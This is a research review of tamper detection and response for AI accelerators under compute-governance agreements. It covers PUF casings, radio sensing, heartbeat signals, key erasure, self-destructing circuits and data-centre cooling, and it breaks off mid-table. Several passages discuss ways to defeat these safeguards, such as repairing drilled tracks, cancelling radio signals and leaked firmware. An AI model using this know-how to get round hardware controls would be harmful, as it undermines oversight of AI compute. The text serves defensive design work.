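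A light sensor inside an opaque casing can detect an opening. A voltage sensor can detect the disturbances that attackers use to make a processor skip a security check. Modules also need protection against eavesdropping, since a working processor emits signals that can reveal its keys. The 4758 has an aluminium shield and a filter on its power supply to guard against this. The shield sits beneath the mesh to stop attackers from cutting a slot in it, which would act as an antenna.

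All these sensors depend on the exact parts in the module. *Tamper Resistance* gives the example of a product that passes a memory test with one make of chip and fails a year later with newer chips of the same make. The manufacturer has no reason to keep the tested property constant, because most customers don't care about it. A chipmaker buying parts for millions of accelerators would have to repeat the tests on new batches.

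### What level 4 requires

FIPS 140 is the US government standard that the H100 passed at level 2. At level 4, the highest, the casing must be very likely to detect penetration from any direction, and the module must then immediately erase any unencrypted keys. It must also protect its secrets when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. The 4758 was the first commercial product to pass at this level.

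The levels are an imperfect measure of how hard a casing is to penetrate. Hewlett-Packard obtained certificates at both level 3 and level 4 for the Atalla module, and Immler and colleagues found that the only apparent difference was the response to extreme temperatures. IBM engineers had proposed six levels of protection, but the government adopted only the lowest three and the highest, which left a wide gap between levels 3 and 4 where many of the better commercial products fell.

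IBM classed attackers as clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and built the 4758 to resist the last group. Outsiders can now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to have. FIPS 140-3, the current version of the FIPS 140 standard, came into force in 2019 and takes its detailed requirements from international standards.

### How researchers got secrets out of the IBM 4758

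Researchers found ways to extract secrets from the 4758, a level 4 device, without getting through its casing. Anderson and his students worked on the device from 2000 to 2005 and, he writes, "never figured out how to attack the hardware".

The module's weakness was in the banking software that most owners ran on it. Anderson and Mike Bond found that a programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of permitted commands that made the module reveal PINs or keys. Many of the flaws existed because the software had to stay compatible with older equipment. The module's operating system had a mathematical proof of correctness, but the proof did not cover the banking commands.

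In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a worse problem in a module from another manufacturer, Gemalto. A memory error let them install their own firmware and download all the module's secrets.

A guarantee processor would face the same risk, since it has to accept new rules, descriptions of clusters and requests for keys. Each additional command gives an attacker more unexpected sequences to try. Petrie's security blocks are safer in this respect because they accept only licences, though they do much less.

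### A casing that yields its own key

The modules described so far store a key and erase it when a sensor triggers an alarm. An attacker who disables the alarm first can still take the key. If the casing is built as a physically unclonable function (PUF), the device does not need to store the key. It calculates the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the casing each time it starts, and damage to the casing changes the result. Immler and Uppund (2019), in *New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs)*, compare this to biometrics for objects.

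Immler, Obermaier and colleagues built such a cover from the flexible circuit material that electronics factories already use, and measured 115 copies. Each cover is about 14 cm square. Its 16 transmitting electrodes cross 16 receiving electrodes in a second layer, forming 256 sensing areas. An electrical shield encloses both layers.

Each area has a capacitance of about 45 picofarads. The random variation that identifies a cover is around 30 femtofarads, or one part in 1,500. To isolate it, the circuit sends opposite signals through two neighbouring transmitting electrodes. Their shared capacitance cancels out, and the receiver measures only the difference. This leaves 128 values. One pass over the cover takes 38 milliseconds, and repeating it ten times reduces the measurement noise to about half a femtofarad.

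The circuit then sorts each value into one of 40 intervals and treats the interval's number as a symbol. On average, the attacker's hardest task is guessing these symbols. Immler and colleagues estimate that each symbol has at least 3.46 bits of unpredictability, or 443 bits for the whole cover.

Two measurements of the same cover are never identical. With intervals scaled to the noise, the average error rate at room temperature was at most 0.1% per value. At that rate, up to 12% of start-ups would contain at least one error across the 128 values, and a single wrong symbol produces a completely different key.

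The device therefore needs error correction. A simplified example with five bits shows how it works:

1. At the factory, the cover gives the response 01101. The device picks a secret bit, say 1, and writes it five times as 11111.
2. It compares the two strings and records a 1 wherever they differ, giving 10010. It stores this "helper data" and discards both strings.
3. At a later start-up, noise changes the last bit of the response, giving 01100. Comparing this with the helper data gives 11110. The majority of the bits are 1, so the device recovers the secret.
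4. If drilling has changed the first three bits of the response, it becomes 10001. The comparison gives 00011, and the device recovers 0, which is wrong.

If the response is random, a thief who reads only the helper data learns nothing about the secret, because a secret bit of 0 and a response of 10010 would also produce the string 10010. A real device repeats the process with longer codes until it has a whole key, which it uses to decrypt its firmware and other secrets. The error correction must be strong enough to fix ordinary noise but too weak to undo the changes caused by a hole in the enclosure.

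### What drilling does to the key

The cover's tracks are 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart, so a hole 0.3 mm across always cuts through the full width of at least one track on each layer. Even if the hole's edge falls just inside one track, the hole spans the rest of that track, the gap and all of the next track.

Cutting a transmitting electrode unbalances its pair and changes all 16 values that depend on it. Cutting a receiving electrode changes one value in each of the other seven pairs. A hole that cuts one of each therefore changes at least 23 values. In practice more changed, because the severed pieces disturbed their neighbours. One hole changed 47 values, and another changed all but one.

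Immler and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by reconnecting the tracks with very thin copper wire. The table shows how many values still changed, and how long a computer making a billion guesses a second would take to try every possibility for them. The last row applies the team's figure of 3.46 bits per value to the repaired small hole.

| Hole | Values changed, out of 128 | Bits lost | Time to try every possibility |
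|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm, no repair | At least 23 | 80 | 38 million years |
| 5 mm, tracks reconnected | 18 | 62 | 146 years |
| 0.3 mm, tracks reconnected | 8 | 28 | 0.3 seconds |

A well-repaired small hole therefore leaves too little damage to protect the key. The attacker would still need to read the remaining values through that hole, and Immler and colleagues know of no way to do so. Repairing the 5 mm hole was also easier than a real attack would be, because the team exposed the chip and reconnected some of the tracks before fitting the cover. However, the times in the table are for an attacker who gets no help from the error correction, which could supply some of the missing values.

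Besides the differences, the circuit measures the total capacitance of each area, which changed noticeably in every attack, including those with repairs. The device can refuse to calculate the key if it finds such a change. While running, it uses the same measurements to detect an intruder, and then erases the keys in its working memory.

X-ray images showed the mesh clearly but revealed nothing useful about the values. Immler and colleagues did not study the seam between the cover and the circuit board or test attempts to remove the cover. A 0.2 mm drill would break at least one track, but a 0.1 mm drill could miss them all. The team aimed for protection comparable to level 3, not level 4.

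### Radio waves in a server

A mesh is practical for a small module but awkward for a whole machine. The server in the radio experiments described below measures 45 × 76 × 9 cm, so its surface is about 0.9 square metres. Covering it would take 46 of Immler's covers, and the covering would need openings for cables and air.

Radio waves can cover a larger space with a few antennas. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2022) placed two antennas inside a metal case. One sends a signal and the other receives it, along with its reflections from the walls and components. A new object in the case changes the reflections. The system records the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz while the case is known to be intact, then compares later measurements with this reference.

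If the strength at one frequency was *b* at the start and is *a* now, the difference is

*d* = 1 − 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²).

The value *d* is zero if nothing has changed. If the strength has risen by 10%, *d* is 0.0045, and if it has doubled, *d* is 0.2. The system averages *d* over the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. Because *d* depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, weak frequencies count as much as strong ones.

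A robot lowered metal needles through small holes in the lid to imitate someone probing the circuits. In an empty aluminium box, the system could detect a needle only 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. Staat and colleagues then tested a working Dell server for ten days, using a 1 mm needle at a depth of 40 mm while the server's processors alternated between idle and full load. The changing load disturbed some frequencies more than others, so the system first briefly measured the intact server and discarded the least stable 30% of frequencies.

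With a threshold that produced no false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. These are good results for a running server, but Staat and colleagues chose the threshold using the same ten days of measurements. A threshold fixed in advance might have produced false alarms or missed more needles.

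The 117 positions also leave out most of the places the radio waves barely reached. The robot could insert a needle at 170 positions. If the system had missed every needle at the other 53, the best detection rate would have been 68%. More antennas could cover some of these areas.

Radio waves are also weak close to a metal wall, typically within a quarter of a wavelength, which is 0.8 to 3.7 cm at these frequencies. The server's main circuit board lies near the bottom of the case, so Staat and colleagues expect an attack from below to be hard to detect. Fixing this would require redesigning the server.

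The needles were metal, which reflects radio waves strongly. A plastic probe with a very thin wire might disturb the signal much less, and Staat and colleagues suggest testing this. The robot also used existing holes, whereas a real intruder would have to make them, and drilling might set off the alarm. The measuring equipment was outside the case, but in a finished product it would have to be inside the area it protects.

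### Deceiving the radio sensor

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) considers an intruder who builds a replica of the machine to learn how a needle changes the signal, then transmits a second signal that cancels the change. In calculations based on measurements in a desktop computer, this attack brought the readings close to normal.

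The defence is a panel with 64 small reflectors. Each can reflect the wave either unchanged or inverted, so the panel has 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, settings. The system chooses a setting secretly, so the intruder no longer knows which signal to send. At the frequencies where the panel had the most influence, fewer than 10% of the disguised needles escaped detection.

The panel also addresses a regulatory problem. The original system uses 7 GHz of radio spectrum, much of which other services need. It detected a 0.3 mm needle at all 250 positions in the desktop computer with that bandwidth, but missed it at 77% of them when limited to 20 MHz at one of the better frequencies. A suitable panel setting improved detection considerably and reduced the disturbance from a cooling fan. But the panel works over only about 1 GHz, so a designer who relies on it gives up the wide bandwidth that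 made the original system sensitive.

At least one company already uses radio sensing to protect parts of critical infrastructure, according to *When the hardware traps criminals* from CASA, a German research centre for computer security. CASA researchers have proposed a similar technique for monitoring nuclear disarmament.

### Enclosures for GPU servers

By the end of 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a mesh, a PUF cover or a radio sensor on a server full of AI accelerators. The closest work is on the response to an alarm. In the 2025 conference talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, Mehmet described tests that physically destroyed Nvidia P100 GPUs, an older data-centre model, but left connecting the destruction mechanism to a tamper sensor for future work.

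The results from smaller machines suggest combining three safeguards. A cover like Immler's could enclose the guarantee processor, which is small and produces relatively little heat. Radio sensing could monitor the rest of the server, and inspectors could check seals on the outside. Each safeguard would compensate for some weaknesses of the others. For example, an intruder with a plastic probe might evade the radio sensor but would still have to get through the cover to reach the keys.

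The connection between the guarantee processor and the accelerator would be the weak point. If the two are on separate boards, the wires between them lie outside the cover, where only the radio sensor protects them. An intruder who reached those wires might be able to operate the accelerator directly, without touching the guarantee processor or its keys. Encrypting the connection would prevent this only if the accelerator had its own key and rejected unencrypted instructions, and that key would need protection too. Putting both chips under one cover would protect the wires as well, but the cover would then have to let out all the accelerator's heat.

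## What happens after tampering is detected

When an enclosure's sensors detect a drill, the device inside has to act before the intruder reaches it. It could send a warning, stop the accelerator, erase its keys or destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne argue that the right response depends on the safeguard's purpose. An inspector needs evidence of tampering, whereas a regulator trying to stop smugglers needs the chip to stop working permanently.

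### From an alert to destruction

| Response | Purpose | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Gets staff or a regulator to investigate | Someone checks the device |
| Suspension | Stops work while people find out what happened | An authorised person resets the device |
| Key erasure | Protects secret data and prevents forged evidence | A trusted party inspects the device and installs new keys |
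| Permanent disablement | Stops the owner from using the accelerator without its safeguard | A new accelerator |
| Physical destruction | Does the same, and makes the chip harder to study | A new accelerator, and perhaps repairs to the machine around it |

Alerts and key erasure may be enough for an agreement that relies on inspections. They would not stop an owner who openly breaks the agreement, because an accelerator can multiply matrices without any secret keys.

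Some responses are milder than a suspension. *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) describes a circuit from Columbia University that monitors the wires between a processor and its memory. A probe touching a wire slightly changes the wire's capacitance, and the circuit can then signal the processor to encrypt its traffic. The computer keeps working and avoids the overhead of constant encryption.

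A device can also combine several responses. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* presents a prototype for military electronics that distinguishes four kinds of physical attack from two kinds of normal environments. Its layered responses and recovery procedure reduce false alarms and keep the prototype working longer.

### Silence as an alarm

An ordinary alarm sends a message only when something goes wrong. An intruder can defeat it by cutting the line first, because the security staff can't tell a cut line from a quiet day. Alarm engineers dealt with this long ago by keeping a voltage on the line at all times, so that any break is noticeable. computer.rip's *calling in the alarm* (2023) calls this supervision.

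*The "Town Crier" Approach to Monitoring* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) applies the same idea to nuclear cargo. A monitor sends an "All OK" signal every second while its sensors are undisturbed. If it detects an intruder, it erases the secret codes it needs to produce the signal. An intruder therefore raises the alarm by either blocking the signal or setting off a sensor.

An accelerator could do this with digital signatures:

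1. The guarantee processor checks its sensors.
2. If the readings are normal, it signs a short message containing its identity and a counter that rises each time.
3. The receiver checks the signature and rejects any counter value it has already seen, so an intruder cannot replay an old message.
4. If the sensors detect tampering, the processor erases its signing key and can never produce another valid message.
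5. If no valid message arrives within the permitted time, the receiver treats the device as compromised and someone goes to look at it.

The messages travel only outwards, so the device does not have to accept commands from the inspectors. They are also very short, which limits how much secret information anyone could hide in them.

Johnston and colleagues used a one-time pad instead of signatures. The sender and receiver share a list of random numbers in advance and use each number once. At one byte a second, a year's supply takes up 32 megabytes. An intruder without the list has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the next byte and a 1 in 16.8 million chance of guessing three in a row. Johnston and colleagues point out that the one-time pad is the only cipher mathematically proven to be unbreakable, whereas attackers may find ways to break the others. However, the inspectors have to load a secret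 list into every device.

The team tested a prototype in a delivery truck, using two laptops and cheap sensors, some made for school science lessons. Only one of 616,322 signals failed to arrive. The system detected all 16 intrusions in the main tests and another 30 in shorter ones. These results are encouraging for the signal but are weak evidence about the sensors, because every intruder either opened the back door or climbed in from the cab.

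Even that low loss rate would cause frequent false alarms in a large data centre. If 100,000 accelerators each sent a message every second, one message would go missing about every six seconds. If the receiver waited for two consecutive losses from the same accelerator before raising the alarm, a false alarm would occur about once every 44 days, provided the losses were independent. A network fault would break that assumption by blocking messages from many devices at once. Johnston and colleagues recommend sending the same signal through different kinds of channel, such as a cable and a radio, so that only one has to work. The gap the receiver tolerates between messages must still be shorter than the time an intruder needs.

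Monitoring staff also cannot tell from silence alone why a device has stopped reporting, so some burglar-alarm companies check for jamming as well as missing messages. SecurityInfoWatch's *Interface Systems Integrates JamAlert With TamperShield Alarm Monitoring Service* describes one service that combines both checks with live video so that staff can decide whether a threat is credible.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI chips periodically confirm to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with them. This would work well when the authority can send an inspector. But a smuggler would not care that a stolen chip had stopped reporting unless its licence would then expire.

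### Erasing keys

Key erasure is the best-established automatic response. Staat and colleagues cite a commercial security module that erases its secrets when its internal tamper switch is triggered. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so overwriting it takes almost no time.

A model takes longer to erase. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which it can access at about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so overwriting all of it would take at least 27 milliseconds. The accelerator would also have to be working and accepting commands. If the memory were encrypted, the device could erase just the key, which would leave the data in place but unreadable.

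Petrie and Aarne point out that a device should report tampering as well as erase its secrets. Otherwise the owner might load new data onto an accelerator that an intruder had already altered. A missing "all OK" message would warn the owner.

To stop an accelerator from working, the device has to erase something the accelerator needs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing either the key that a GPU requires to start up or the calibration constants for its connections. These constants compensate for small differences between chips, and without them the chip may not communicate reliably.

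### Firmware that only an intact enclosure can unlock

If someone drills through a physical unclonable function (PUF) casing, like the cover that Immler's group made, the device can no longer calculate the key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware, so the firmware stays encrypted. If the accelerator is already running, its firmware would be in working memory, so the device would also have to halt the accelerator.

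This lock has a serious weakness, because accelerators of the same model normally run the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could unlock every device. Secure boot would not prevent this if the leaked copy were genuine, since it would carry a valid signature.

Calibration constants would be a better choice in this respect, because a leaked set might work on only one chip. But an attacker who obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure could measure new constants for each chip. Many employees and machines have to use that procedure, so keeping it secret is a poor basis for a permanent lock.

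### Damaging the chip with electricity

Physical damage avoids the problem of leaked firmware. Petrie and Aarne's simplest proposal is to charge large capacitors during normal operation. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the capacitors would discharge into critical parts of the chip at a higher voltage than the circuits can tolerate. This needs no change to the accelerator's main chip, so manufacturers could add it to existing designs.

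The discharge could be very fast. A capacitor loses about 95% of its charge in 3*RC*, where *R* is the resistance of the circuit and *C* is the capacitance. With a resistance of 0.1 ohms and a capacitance of one millifarad, that is 0.3 milliseconds. An intruder who cut the connection between the capacitors and the chip would disarm the mechanism, so both have to be inside the protected area.

Antifuses, the one-way links that Petrie's security blocks could use to count licences, would be harder to disconnect. Petrie and colleagues propose spreading thousands or millions of them through the accelerator and designing its multiplication circuits to stop working once the antifuses close. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy to close them. Designers would have to plan this from the start, so it cannot protect existing chips.

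The time needed depends on the number of antifuses and how many close at once. If each takes 10 microseconds to close, closing a million one after another would take 10 seconds, but closing them in groups of 1,000 would take 10 milliseconds. Larger groups need more current at once, which is a reason to place many small capacitors around the chip.

Petrie and colleagues leave open whether an automated focused ion beam could repair the antifuses. At one repair a minute, repairing a million antifuses would take almost two years. But an attacker might not need to repair them all if a partly restored chip were still useful.

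### The "circuit suicide" chip

At the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2024, researchers from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell presented a physical unclonable function (PUF) that can destroy itself (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024, *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction*). This PUF is a circuit inside a chip rather than a casing around it, and tiny differences between its transistors produce the bits of a secret key.

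Moore describes a self-destruct circuit that applies 2.5 volts to the lines to transistors that normally work at less than 1 volt. This causes two kinds of damage. The larger current pushes metal atoms out of place in the narrowest wires until gaps form. The higher voltage also breaks down the thin insulating layer inside each transistor, which causes short circuits.

Both effects are forms of ageing, which the extra voltage speeds up. Moore does not say how quickly they act, which would matter a great deal if they had to take effect before an intruder succeeded.

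The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that a code or tampering with the metal case could trigger the damage. Someone could use the code before recycling a computer, for example. The researchers had applied for a patent and did not know when a product might follow. They demonstrated the circuit on a test chip, according to Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*.

In Marvell's *self destructing encryption keys and static and dynamic entropy in one chip*, the keys are what self-destruct, so "circuit suicide" makes the result sound broader than it is. Such a circuit could replace ordinary key erasure with something much harder to reverse, but it would disable an accelerator only if the designers had made some essential function depend on the key.

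### Heat and explosives

Nanothermite is a mixture of extremely small particles that react with each other and release intense heat. O'Gara and colleagues describe putting a thin layer of it on the chip's surface, where an electrical pulse from a capacitor would ignite it. Manufacturers could apply the layer when they package the chip, without changing the circuits. The damage would be unmistakable and would make the design harder to copy. Petrie and colleagues caution that nanothermite could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard. Other proposals use acid, or a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip.

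The only tests covered here on a data-centre accelerator used explosives. Mehmet argued in the 2025 conference talk that commercial detonators would be cheaper and simpler than nanothermite, and that destroying the chip gives a stronger guarantee than erasing keys. A licensed contractor carried out eight tests with Nvidia P100s. Four destroyed the chip, one only dislodged it, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The tests show that an explosive can destroy an accelerator, but only one of the four successes used the arrangement Mehmet recommends, which is far too little evidence to call that method reliable.

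An explosive device would also need permits for storage and transport, trained installers, and a safe method of disposal. Mehmet proposes a sealed unit that ordinary staff could handle, but nobody appears to have certified one. Putting 100,000 such units in a building where technicians work every day would be hard to justify when an electrical method might do the same job.

| Method | Trigger | Speed | Can existing boards use it? | Closest demonstration |
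|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors discharged into the chip | Tamper sensor | Possibly under a millisecond | Yes | No published accelerator test found |
| Antifuses throughout the chip | Tamper sensor or loss of power | Depends on how many close at once | No | No published accelerator test found |
| Loss of the firmware key | Damage to a PUF casing, or a tamper sensor | Immediate if the device also halts the chip; otherwise at the next start-up | Possibly, with the chipmaker's help | PUF cover tested without an accelerator |
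| Nanothermite | Electrical pulse after a sensor alarm | Fast once ignited | Not finished chips, because it goes on during packaging | No published accelerator test found |
| Self-destructing PUF | A code or tampering with the case | Not given by Moore | No | Test chip |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated tamper responses that destroy a chip's capabilities as moderately feasible and one to five years away. That estimate is plausible because the electrical methods use familiar parts. The harder task is connecting them to sensors that almost never miss an intruder or raise a false alarm.

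### The race with the intruder

A response works only if

*t*(sense) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(attack),

where *t*(attack) is the time between the first detectable disturbance and the moment when the intruder can read the secret or disconnect the response. Petrie and Aarne estimate that active sensors respond within roughly milliseconds, while calculating a key from a PUF might take seconds.

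A drill advancing 5 mm a second would move 0.2 mm during one 38-millisecond measurement pass over the capacitance cover that Immler's group tested. It would move 1.9 mm during ten passes, which reduce measurement noise. If the device checked the cover only by recalculating its key, and that took five seconds, the drill could travel 25 mm and might already have reached the circuits. The design therefore needs a gap between the cover and the electronics, as well as continuous monitoring like that of Immler's cover to supplement the key calculation.

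The key is still briefly exposed when the device calculates it, because it passes through wires and temporary memory. An attacker with a fine probe or a laser might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the casing so that nobody can reach those wires without first damaging the PUF.

Relying on one processor to interpret the sensor readings and decide whether to respond creates another weakness, since an intruder could attack that processor. Petrie and colleagues propose letting several sensors trigger the response independently. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms could also check and trigger each other, which would stop attackers from studying each one in isolation.

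### When the power is off

An intruder who waits until the machine is unplugged doesn't have to act faster than the safeguard. A battery could keep the sensors running in storage and transit. If the sensors drew 0.1 milliamps, a 2,400 milliamp-hour battery would last 24,000 hours, or 2.7 years. At one milliamp, it would last 100 days. Keeping capacitors charged so they are ready to damage the chip would take extra energy.

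The designer also has to decide what happens when the battery runs out. If nothing happens, a thief can simply wait until the sensors lose power. Petrie and colleagues would therefore make the loss of battery power trigger the tamper response. The device would need enough stored energy to complete that response. An honest buyer would also receive a disabled accelerator if the delivery sat in a warehouse for too long.

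O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power throughout shipment, much as transport companies refrigerate some goods. This is feasible for a valuable rack, but the power supply is one more thing that can fail in transit.

A PUF casing does not need a battery, because the key does not exist while the device is off. If someone damages the casing during that time, the device cannot recover the key later. The casing therefore protects secrets well without power, but it cannot destroy an unpowered accelerator. Locking the accelerator still depends on encrypted firmware, which carries a risk of leaks.

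### Responses that people can undo

A reversible response reduces the harm from false alarms. If a technician bumps a server and a sensor misreads the movement, an authorised person can inspect the machine and reset it. But the reset is also a target for attackers, and if the owner could reset a device alone, a suspension would barely slow an owner who wanted to tamper with it. The reset should therefore require a signature from an outside authority, or from a quorum, after someone has checked the enclosure.

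A signed maintenance command could let technicians open an enclosure for repairs without disabling the accelerator, but an intruder who forged the command could do the same. Erasing the keys before opening the enclosure would be safer. The authority could install new ones after inspecting the repair.

If a chip permanently damages itself when it detects tampering, an attacker cannot exploit a reset, but can still practise on other chips. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) notes that someone with many chips can destroy several and still succeed eventually, and cites a successful attack on a security chip with strong tamper protection.

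How well permanent disablement protects chips depends on the attacker's aim. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with 50 chips has a 92% chance of breaking into at least one. That might be enough to steal a secret that all the chips share. An attacker who wants 10,000 working accelerators would need about 200,000 and would destroy 190,000 of them. Practice could improve the odds considerably, but permanent disablement is still a much better defence against bulk use than against the theft of a shared secret.

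A staged response suits the uncertain cases better. An unusual temperature could trigger an alert and a pause, while a cut track in the enclosure could trigger immediate key erasure. Permanently damaging the chip makes sense only if an agreement has to hold against the chip's owner and several measurements clearly indicate a breach. Waiting for that confirmation gives a fast intruder more time, so the device should erase its keys before any decision to damage the chip.

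### Setting off the response on purpose

A device that can disable an accelerator is useful to a saboteur. Petrie and colleagues' design requirements include preventing anyone from maliciously triggering the response at scale. A person with a drill can ruin only one machine at a time, and this is hardly easier than smashing it. The greater danger is a software flaw, a forged command or a cooling system fault that affects thousands of machines at once.

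The first version of the Columbia circuit raised false alarms at high temperatures and missed real probes below room temperature. The team fixed this by adding a temperature sensor that adjusts the alarm threshold. If a detector with a similar flaw controlled a self-destruct mechanism, someone who could raise the temperature of a data centre might destroy its accelerators without touching them.

Requiring several sensors to agree makes sabotage harder but also helps intruders. Suppose a device has three independent sensors. Each detects 90% of real intrusions, and a saboteur has a 10% chance of fooling each one into raising an alarm.

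| Sensors that must agree | Real intrusions detected | Chance that sabotage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two out of three sensors to detect tampering before the safeguard permanently damages the hardware is a reasonable compromise, while any one sensor could trigger an alert. The sensors should measure different things, because heat might make three identical sensors give false readings at once.

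The trigger for permanent damage should not be connected to the network. A missing "all OK" message should prompt an inspection but never destroy a chip, because otherwise anyone could disable the whole site by cutting a cable.

Owners might set off the response on purpose. An owner who had broken an agreement could drill into the machines before an inspection, causing them to erase their keys and perhaps their records, and then blame an accident. Physical destruction of the chip would help the owner even more, because it could remove traces of how someone had tampered with it.

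Copying the evidence elsewhere in advance would preserve it if the owner destroyed the machine. *Monitoring Systems*, a textbook chapter on alarms and meters, describes how nuclear inspectors use sensors to create an "immediate, indelible, and remote log" of material movements. Guarantee processors could likewise send signed, encrypted summaries of their records at regular intervals. If they did so every hour, an owner who destroyed a machine could hide at most the last hour of its work, and inspectors could tell from the missing summary which hour to ask about.

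## Heat, repairs and false alarms in a working data centre

A casing that suits a bank's coprocessor may be useless around a GPU, because AI accelerators run very hot and fail often. Sealed security modules like the bank's run cool, and their owners can replace one that breaks.

IBM's installation manual for its 4769 coprocessor, a successor to the 4758, lists a maximum draw of about 23 watts (IBM, 2021). Petrie and Aarne planned for chips of up to 1,200 watts, such as Nvidia's B200, but Nvidia's newer Rubin chip draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the power setting, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). At the higher setting, one chip gives off about as much heat as an electric kettle, or about 100 times as much as the coprocessor.

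Nvidia says its racks of 72 Rubin chips are now in full production. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling that can remove 227 kilowatts per rack. Walton reports in *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* that Nvidia's next racks, due in 2027, may draw around 600 kilowatts.

### Getting the heat out

One option is to put a thin sensing barrier between the chip and its cold plate, the metal block through which coolant flows. The barrier makes the chip hotter by

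Δ*T* = *Pt*/(*kA*),

where *P* is the chip's power, *t* is the barrier's thickness, *k* is how well the material conducts heat and *A* is the contact area. Take a barrier 0.1 mm thick, a contact area of 50 square centimetres and a Rubin chip at 2,300 watts. Ordinary plastic film, with a *k* of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would add 230°C and destroy the chip. A ceramic such as aluminium nitride, with a *k* of about 170, would add only 0.3°C.

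A ceramic barrier would still create an extra joint, and joints conduct heat poorly unless something fills the tiny gaps between the surfaces. Nvidia fills the joint above the Rubin chip with liquid metal and plates both surfaces with gold to prevent corrosion. Liquid metal conducts electricity, so the barrier's sensing tracks would have to be inside the ceramic.

Another option is to enclose the cold plate as well and run the coolant lines through the enclosure wall. This has become easier because Rubin trays (the drawer-like units that slide into a rack) have no fans. Blackwell trays still remove 15% of their heat with air, so their enclosures would need vents. For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vents with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape.

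The two main boards in a Rubin tray draw 4,800 watts each. Cooling both takes about 14 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10°C. A similar foam layer in the coolant line would slow the flow, and loose fragments could block the cold plate's channels, which are only 0.1 mm apart. A bend in the pipe and a sensing mesh around it might be more practical.

A sealed loop would leave no open path for a probe, because coolant would circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the wall. If the exchanger needed the building's water to be 5°C colder than the coolant, that water would have to arrive at 40°C instead of the 45°C that Rubin racks accept. Nvidia promotes the higher temperature because outside air can cool the water without refrigeration, and a colder supply would lose some of that advantage. The loop would also need a pump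 that nobody could repair without breaking the seal.

Owners could accept slightly slower chips instead. Chu and colleagues report that the 2,300-watt setting raises a rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less. Running at 1,800 watts would therefore cut each chip's heat by 22% and reduce its speed only modestly. For a fully liquid-cooled tray, coolant lines through the wall look like the simplest choice, though nobody appears to have published a thermal test of such an enclosure.

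### How often the hardware breaks

Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and hardware caused 78% of the unexpected ones, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 run, with eight GPUs per server, had 3.8, so the rate had fallen by about 40%. But the recurring job used twice as many servers and was still interrupted about every 2.6 hours.

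Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate of 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Network links alone could account for many of these failures. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of links that last five years, or 43,800 hours, on average. Among 100,000 such links, the first failure would come after about 26 minutes.

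Some interruptions can be fixed without opening a machine. Of the 678 interruptions in Meta's breakdown, 370 involved memory, processors, drives or other parts inside a server, and many of the rest were software faults or crashes that a restart could fix. But *From Detection to Recovery* notes that operators also remove machines because they are slow or as a precaution, as well as for confirmed defects. At Meta, seven servers that produced wrong numbers caused 37 interruptions, and finding the causes took between several hours and several days.

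*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. At those rates, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 server failures each month. If an outside inspector spent two hours checking and resealing each one, the site would need three to eight full-time inspectors.

Better software can make repairs less urgent. In ordinary large-scale training, every GPU has to work at once, and restarting a 100,000-GPU job takes up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time goes into useful training. Salpekar and colleagues divide the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model. When one GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. This raises the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. The method also suits sealed enclosures, because operators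 can leave a faulty machine in place until an inspector arrives while training continues without it.

### Where to put the boundary

A larger enclosure needs less redesign of the equipment inside, but it contains more parts that can fail. The table uses Nvidia's Rubin rack, which has two accelerators on each main board and four in each tray.

| Boundary | Access for repairs | Spare capacity inside | Accelerators exposed by one breach |
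|---|---|---|---|
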